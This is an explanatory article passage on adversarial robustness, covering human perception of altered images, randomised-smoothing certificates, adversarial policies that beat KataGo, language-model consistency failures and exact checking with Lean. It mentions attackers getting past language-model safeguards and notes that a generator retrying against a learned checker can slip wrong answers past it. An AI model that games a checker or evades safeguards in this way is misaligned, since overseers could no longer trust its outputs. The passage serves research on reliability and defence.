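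The two 90% figures may also agree by coincidence. People scored about 25 points higher on the original images than on the altered ones, so they mislabelled roughly a tenth of the originals too. These mislabelled originals account for about 3 of the 9.5 points that people lose. The human figure also depends on the network under attack. An attack on a fragile network hardly changes how an image looks, whereas fooling a robust one often requires changing the features that people use. Attacks on later networks may therefore produce more invalid images, which would lower the human figure.

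Invalid images explain only part of the current gap. Without them, the network's robust accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises from 90.46% to 96.46%, which leaves a difference of about 17 points between the network and people.

Later evidence supports the existence of invalid images but gives little indication of how common they are. In a lecture, Fort showed the audience two pictures altered within 8/255 to fool his network and gave them a short list of classes to choose from. Like the network, most people chose a road for the picture of a house and a mountain for the picture of the sea. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports that people noticed alterations at 8/255 more than 80% of the time and at 4/255 more than half the time. Changes at 8/255 are therefore often visible, though people can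 notice a change without being misled by it.

### How robust human vision is

Human vision is the usual evidence that far more robust recognition is possible. An ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 0.0% on RobustBench, while people still recognise most of the images that fool even the best network. The comparison is uneven because an attacker can calculate a network's gradients and tailor each change to it, but nobody can do this to a person. The human score of 90.46% comes from images designed to fool networks, so an attack aimed at people might lower it.

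Several experiments suggest that human perception has weaknesses such an attack could exploit. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Elsayed and colleagues in which altered images misled people, but only when they had little time to look. In a 2023 study by Gaziv and colleagues, small ℓ2 changes to ImageNet photographs misled people even without time pressure, especially when the changes came from an attack on a robust network. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, also found that changes made to fool networks can sway people.

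An attacker's change to a picture can influence people's choices without making them misidentify the object. When people must choose between two labels that don't fit the picture, a slight preference for the attacker's label shows that the change had an effect. If they could give any answer, they might still name the original object.

In a related debate, studies have reached conflicting results because they gave people different answers to choose from. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels machines give to adversarial images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found only weak agreement between people and networks, which dropped to nearly chance once the experimenters controlled which images and answers people saw. Much of the earlier agreement seemed to come from educated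 guesses based on features such as colour.

These experiments weaken the claim that small changes never affect people. But people still come nowhere near failing completely, as an ordinary network does, except perhaps when the attack is generated using a network that relies on many of the same features as people.

It is unclear how many features robust networks share with people. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which two robust ImageNet networks labeled differently. One network might label a picture a lion and the other a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels. Each of the four networks tested agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made for its pairings with other networks. A person's choice matched the majority vote of the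 other people about 86% of the time.

The four networks average 50% by design, because one network in each pair always agrees with a given person and the other does not. The experiment found that none of the four did better than the rest. A fairer test used 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Even this comparison favours people, because the search picked images to divide networks, not people.

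Among the 17 networks, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training controls a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around natural images, and their pictures lay outside it. Salvatore and colleagues found smaller perceptual manifolds in more robust networks, but a smaller manifold can still have its edges in the wrong places. The experiment by Reznik and colleagues does not test the 90% ceiling, because its pictures were not slightly altered photographs.

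### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

Any robust accuracy measured with attacks could fall when someone finds a better attack. A certificate avoids this by proving that no change within a given distance alters the predicted label. RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 network from 2020 that has certificates for 32.24% of images at a distance of 8/255. Its accuracy under attack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between these two figures, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

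Randomised smoothing can certify much larger networks, because it needs no knowledge of how they work. It adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σ to every value of an image, many times over, and returns the label that the network gives most often. Cohen and colleagues gave its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). If the network gives the winning label to a share p of all noisy copies, with p above one half, then no ℓ2 change shorter than

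R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Moving the image by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. Among all networks with the same p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Its share of votes falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than R.

With σ = 0.25, or about 64 grey levels, and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58, slightly more than the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10. In practice, p has to be estimated from a finite sample. Even if 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, we can conclude only that p is at least 0.993, with 99.9% confidence. That gives a guaranteed distance of 2.46σ.

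The guarantee is much weaker under the ℓ∞ norm. For an image with d values, it covers ℓ∞ changes only up to σ·Φ⁻¹(p)/√d, because a change's ℓ2 norm can be √d times its ℓ∞ norm. The table uses p = 0.99.

| Images | Guaranteed change per value with σ = 0.25 | Usual budget | σ needed to guarantee the usual budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 2.7 grey levels | 8 grey levels | 0.75 |
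| ImageNet, 150,528 values | 0.4 grey levels | 4 grey levels | 2.6 |

Noise with a standard deviation of 2.6, more than twice the full range from black to white, would bury most photographs.

Using another kind of noise does not remove the factor √d. Suppose the noise is independent for each value and follows any distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s. Its average over all d values has standard deviation s/√d. Consider a network that compares an image's average brightness with a threshold, and an image whose average lies 10s/√d below it. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity is far from its mean, at least 99% of the noisy copies fall below the threshold. Raising every value by 20s/√d puts at least 99% of them above it, which changes the label. A certificate based only on p being at least 0.99 must also hold for this network, so it can never guarantee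 that the label stays the same under an ℓ∞ change of 20s/√d.

A particular smoothed network may be far more robust than its certificate guarantees. With Gaussian noise, a network that depends on only one input value withstands an ℓ∞ change of σ·Φ⁻¹(p), which is √d times the guaranteed amount. Larger images can also tolerate more noise. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image to 224 by 224 pixels lets a network average each block of 7 by 7 pixels, which reduces the noise sevenfold. The network can then tolerate seven times as much noise, which exactly offsets the sevenfold increase in √d. Photographs with real fine detail gain less, because averaging removes some of that detail too.

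## Whether brittleness limits reliability outside image classification

Some researchers treat adversarial examples as evidence about learned systems in general. In 2023, Higham applied the impossibility theorems to regulation. The European Union's AI Act, then still a proposal, required technical robustness from high-risk systems, and a British policy paper listed safety, security and robustness among its principles. Higham argued that such goals are, in a well-defined sense, "mathematically unachievable". He concluded that regulators must define these terms precisely and acknowledge the known limits of algorithms.

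Salvatore and colleagues base a similar warning on the number of possible inputs. Aligning an AI system with human intentions means making it behave well across an exponentially large space of images and texts. They argue that this may be even harder than making image classifiers robust, which researchers have failed to do in more than a decade.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to attacks on machine learning. Its co-author Apostol Vassilev said in a NIST statement on the January 2024 edition that some theoretical problems with securing AI algorithms remained unsolved. He told SC Media, in *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, that the March 2025 edition sets out theoretical barriers to robust AI so that organisations know they need other ways to protect their systems. On November 9, NIST (2026) released a new draft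 that concentrates on attacks on AI agents and is open for comment until December 18. The announcement describes a taxonomy of attacks, current challenges and ways to limit the damage, but contains no claim about theoretical limits.

Higham's argument is about guarantees that hold for every permitted input. A system can lack such a guarantee and still fail very rarely in ordinary use.

### Errors that arrive by chance and errors that someone looks for

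In software engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure during future use under stated conditions. Xingyu Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, recommends judging language models by this standard for specified users and conditions, and making a separate case for their security. A benchmark score can contribute to that judgement of reliability if the test inputs match the intended use or a justified argument connects the two.

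Suppose a classifier mislabels one in ten million inputs. How much this matters depends on where the inputs come from.

| Source of the inputs | Result |
|---|---|
| 1,000 random inputs a day | One error about every 27 years |
| 100 million random inputs a day | About ten errors a day |
| An attacker who tries 100 random inputs a second | First error after about 28 hours on average |
| An attacker who can move each input by 0.34 on a 500-dimensional sphere of radius 1 | Errors on at least 99% of inputs |

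The last row follows from the isoperimetric inequality. A cap with one ten-millionth of the sphere begins at a height of 0.23, and 99% of the sphere lies above a height of −0.10. At least 99% of points are therefore within 0.34 of an error.

Prescott and colleagues estimate that concentration of measure forces far fewer errors on photographs than real networks make under attack, so the networks' large losses in accuracy depend on where in the input space they make their errors.

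Ordinary testing can establish a low average error rate, but it can take many inputs. To be 95% confident that the rate is below one in ten million, a tester needs about 30 million random inputs without a single error. Even then, the test gives almost no information about what an attacker could do.

Fixing known errors has the same limitation. Higham cites work by Gorban and colleagues on correcting a large trained system without retraining it, which relies on a simple rule being able to separate one point from nearly all others in high dimensions. On the 500-dimensional sphere, a rule that corrects the label of everything within a distance of 1 of a known error covers only about 2 × 10⁻³³ of the sphere. Such a rule fixes the error if the same input comes back and leaves almost all other answers unchanged. But covering one ten-millionth of the sphere would take more than 10²⁵ of these rules,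 so an attacker can easily find an error that none of them corrects.

### Borderline inputs and shifted data

Small differences also cause errors when nobody is looking for them. In the bean-sorting example, the best dividing line is a combined length and width of 20 mm, and 8.4% of beans fall within 0.4 mm of it. If the machine measures one of these beans twice, a small measurement error can give it two different labels. A better boundary would not help, because many of these beans are truly ambiguous.

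The data can also change after training. Suppose a wet season makes every bean 0.5 mm longer and 0.5 mm wider, while the line stays at 20 mm. The error rate rises from 7.9% to 12.8%, because many more A beans fall on the B side. A supplier who can change each measurement by 0.5 mm can raise the error rate to 24% by making A beans larger and B beans smaller, which pushes both varieties towards the line.

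The patterns that make a classifier easy to attack can also make it fail by accident. The linear classifier that Fawzi and colleagues applied to images of lines relies on a brightness shift of only 0.002 per pixel. If the images are mid-grey on average, dimming the lamp by 1% lowers the average pixel by 0.005, and the classifier then mislabels every image from the brighter class. A change of lamp or camera can alter thousands of pixels in the same way, unlike random noise.

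### Declining to answer

A classifier can avoid some borderline errors by declining to answer and passing the input to a person. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, analysed when it should decline. Suppose a mistake has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c. If the most probable label has probability p, choosing that label has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should decline whenever p is below 1 − c. With two classes, p is never below one half, so declining is worthwhile only if c is less than one half.

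With c = 0.2, the bean-sorting machine declines when the probability of variety B is between 20% and 80%, which means the sum of the two measurements is within 0.69 mm of the line. The table shows the results for several values of c.

| Cost of declining, c | Beans declined | Beans mislabelled | Total cost per 100 beans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine never declines | 0% | 7.9% | 7.9 |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 2.8% | 5.8 |
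| 0.1 | 24.8% | 1.4% | 3.9 |
| 0.01 | 58.2% | 0.12% | 0.7 |

Declining also makes fraud harder. To pass off a typical B bean as an A when c = 0.2, the supplier has to shave 1.35 mm off both its length and its width, instead of 1 mm.

These benefits depend on accurate probabilities. If the machine keeps its old formula with c = 0.2 when the wet season arrives, the share of mislabelled beans more than doubles, from 2.8% to 6.0%. The share it declines rises only from 14.9% to 17.3%, so the operator gets little warning.

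A neural network's confidence can be much further from the true probability. With c = 0.2, Chow's rule would accept all the noise-like images that Salvatore and colleagues sampled from standard networks at over 90% confidence. It would also accept most of the altered digits that fooled Goodfellow and colleagues' maxout network.

An attacker who knows the rule for declining to answer can also search for an input that the network gets wrong with high confidence. If that fails, the attacker can disrupt the service by altering ordinary inputs so that the network declines to answer them.

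### Go programs and language models

A Go program that plays far better than people can still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested KataGo, a leading program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They trained an opponent by having it play repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and training it took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

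The opponent that beat KataGo was poor at ordinary Go, and human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, which KataGo treated as safe until it was too late to prevent its capture. People learned to use the same strategy without a computer's help. Such rings are rare in normal games, so KataGo's training probably included too few of them to correct the mistake.

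Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. They trained KataGo on hand-built positions containing the trick, trained it over several rounds against new attackers, and replaced its convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some defences stopped the known attack, but newly trained opponents beat all three. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variations on the ring. The programs had learned to handle particular versions of the trick but not to judge rings correctly in general.

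The geometric theorems do not explain these defeats. A Go board has 361 points, each empty, black or white. If the points were independent and a program misjudged 1% of positions, the inequality used by Mahloujifar and colleagues would guarantee only that changing 58 points, about a sixth of the board, is enough to turn 99% of positions into ones the program misjudges. In real positions the points are far from independent, and an opponent has to play legal moves and cannot rearrange the stones. Go does resemble image classification in that a system with excellent average performance has rare weaknesses that an automated search can find.

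Attackers have also repeatedly found ways past the safeguards of language models, but text does not follow the distributions that the geometric theorems assume.

Language models also make simple mistakes when no one is attacking them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, in families of four closely related questions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and scored 100% when one success per family was enough. When they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and related questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

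Much of this drop could come from repetition alone. If errors occurred independently, a model with 97% accuracy would get four answers in a row right 88.5% of the time, and eight in a row 78% of the time. Still, the consistent score is more useful for a task that needs many correct answers in a row. A model that reads each invoice correctly 97% of the time will probably make at least one mistake in a batch of 30.

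The scores do not estimate how often these models fail in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions partly for how surprising a failure would be. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google also invited the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. Participants search for these errors by hand rather than by calculating the worst change to an input.

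The exam only partly resembles the problem of adversarial images. Closely related questions get answers of different quality, and errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. But the related questions are separate tasks, not slightly altered copies of one input. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next time, whereas an ordinary image classifier always gives the same image the same label. The geometric theorems don't cover inconsistency across separate tasks or inconsistency from random word choice.

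### Checking the output

A system can be more reliable than its learned part if an exact procedure checks the answers. Suppose a generator is right on only 5% of its attempts and the attempts are independent. In 100 attempts, it produces at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, and an exact checker ensures that the system never returns a wrong one. But if the checker also accepts 1% of wrong answers, 16% of the answers that pass are wrong.

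Another learned model may be a poor checker. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) discusses a test on Blocksworld, a puzzle about moving blocks from one arrangement to another. After a round of revision, GPT-4, a much older model, had produced 55 valid plans and 45 invalid ones. When it judged these plans, it accepted 54 of the valid ones and 38 of the invalid ones, so the share of invalid plans fell only from 45% overall to 41% among those accepted. A simple program that carries out each move and compares the result with the target could have rejected all 45.

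A generator can also unintentionally attack a learned checker if it keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. When the generator cannot solve a problem, each further attempt is another chance to produce a wrong answer that the checker accepts. An exact checker never accepts a wrong answer, however many attempts the generator makes.

Mathematicians can check proofs exactly with proof assistants such as Lean, a programming language in which a small trusted program verifies every step. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that the others might contain errors.

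OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after releasing them, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One manuscript contained a sign error that invalidated an argument, a faulty step that the proof assistant Lean would have rejected. The other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs.

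Errors spread this way whenever new results build on unchecked ones. If each of 20 results has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a proof that needs all of them has an 18% chance of relying on a wrong result. Lean removes this risk for the results it has checked, even though the model that wrote the proofs is fallible.

The same method can protect software against deliberately chosen inputs. De Moura (2026), in his talk *Lean*, described how a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input. No input an attacker chooses can therefore violate the proved property, whereas testing could have covered only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

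Exact checking still requires an exact statement of what counts as correct. Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement as written. The software company noze explains in *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* that a person has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended conjecture, because a mistranslation can produce a true theorem about something else. A proof about software likewise covers only the properties someone has specified.

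Image classification usually has no exact definition of a correct answer. Researchers train networks to recognise dogs because nobody can specify exactly which lists of pixel values show a dog. Randomised smoothing can certify that small changes to an image will not alter its label, but not that the label is right. A second sensor or a human reviewer may catch many mistakes, but both are fallible, and an attacker may be able to fool them too.
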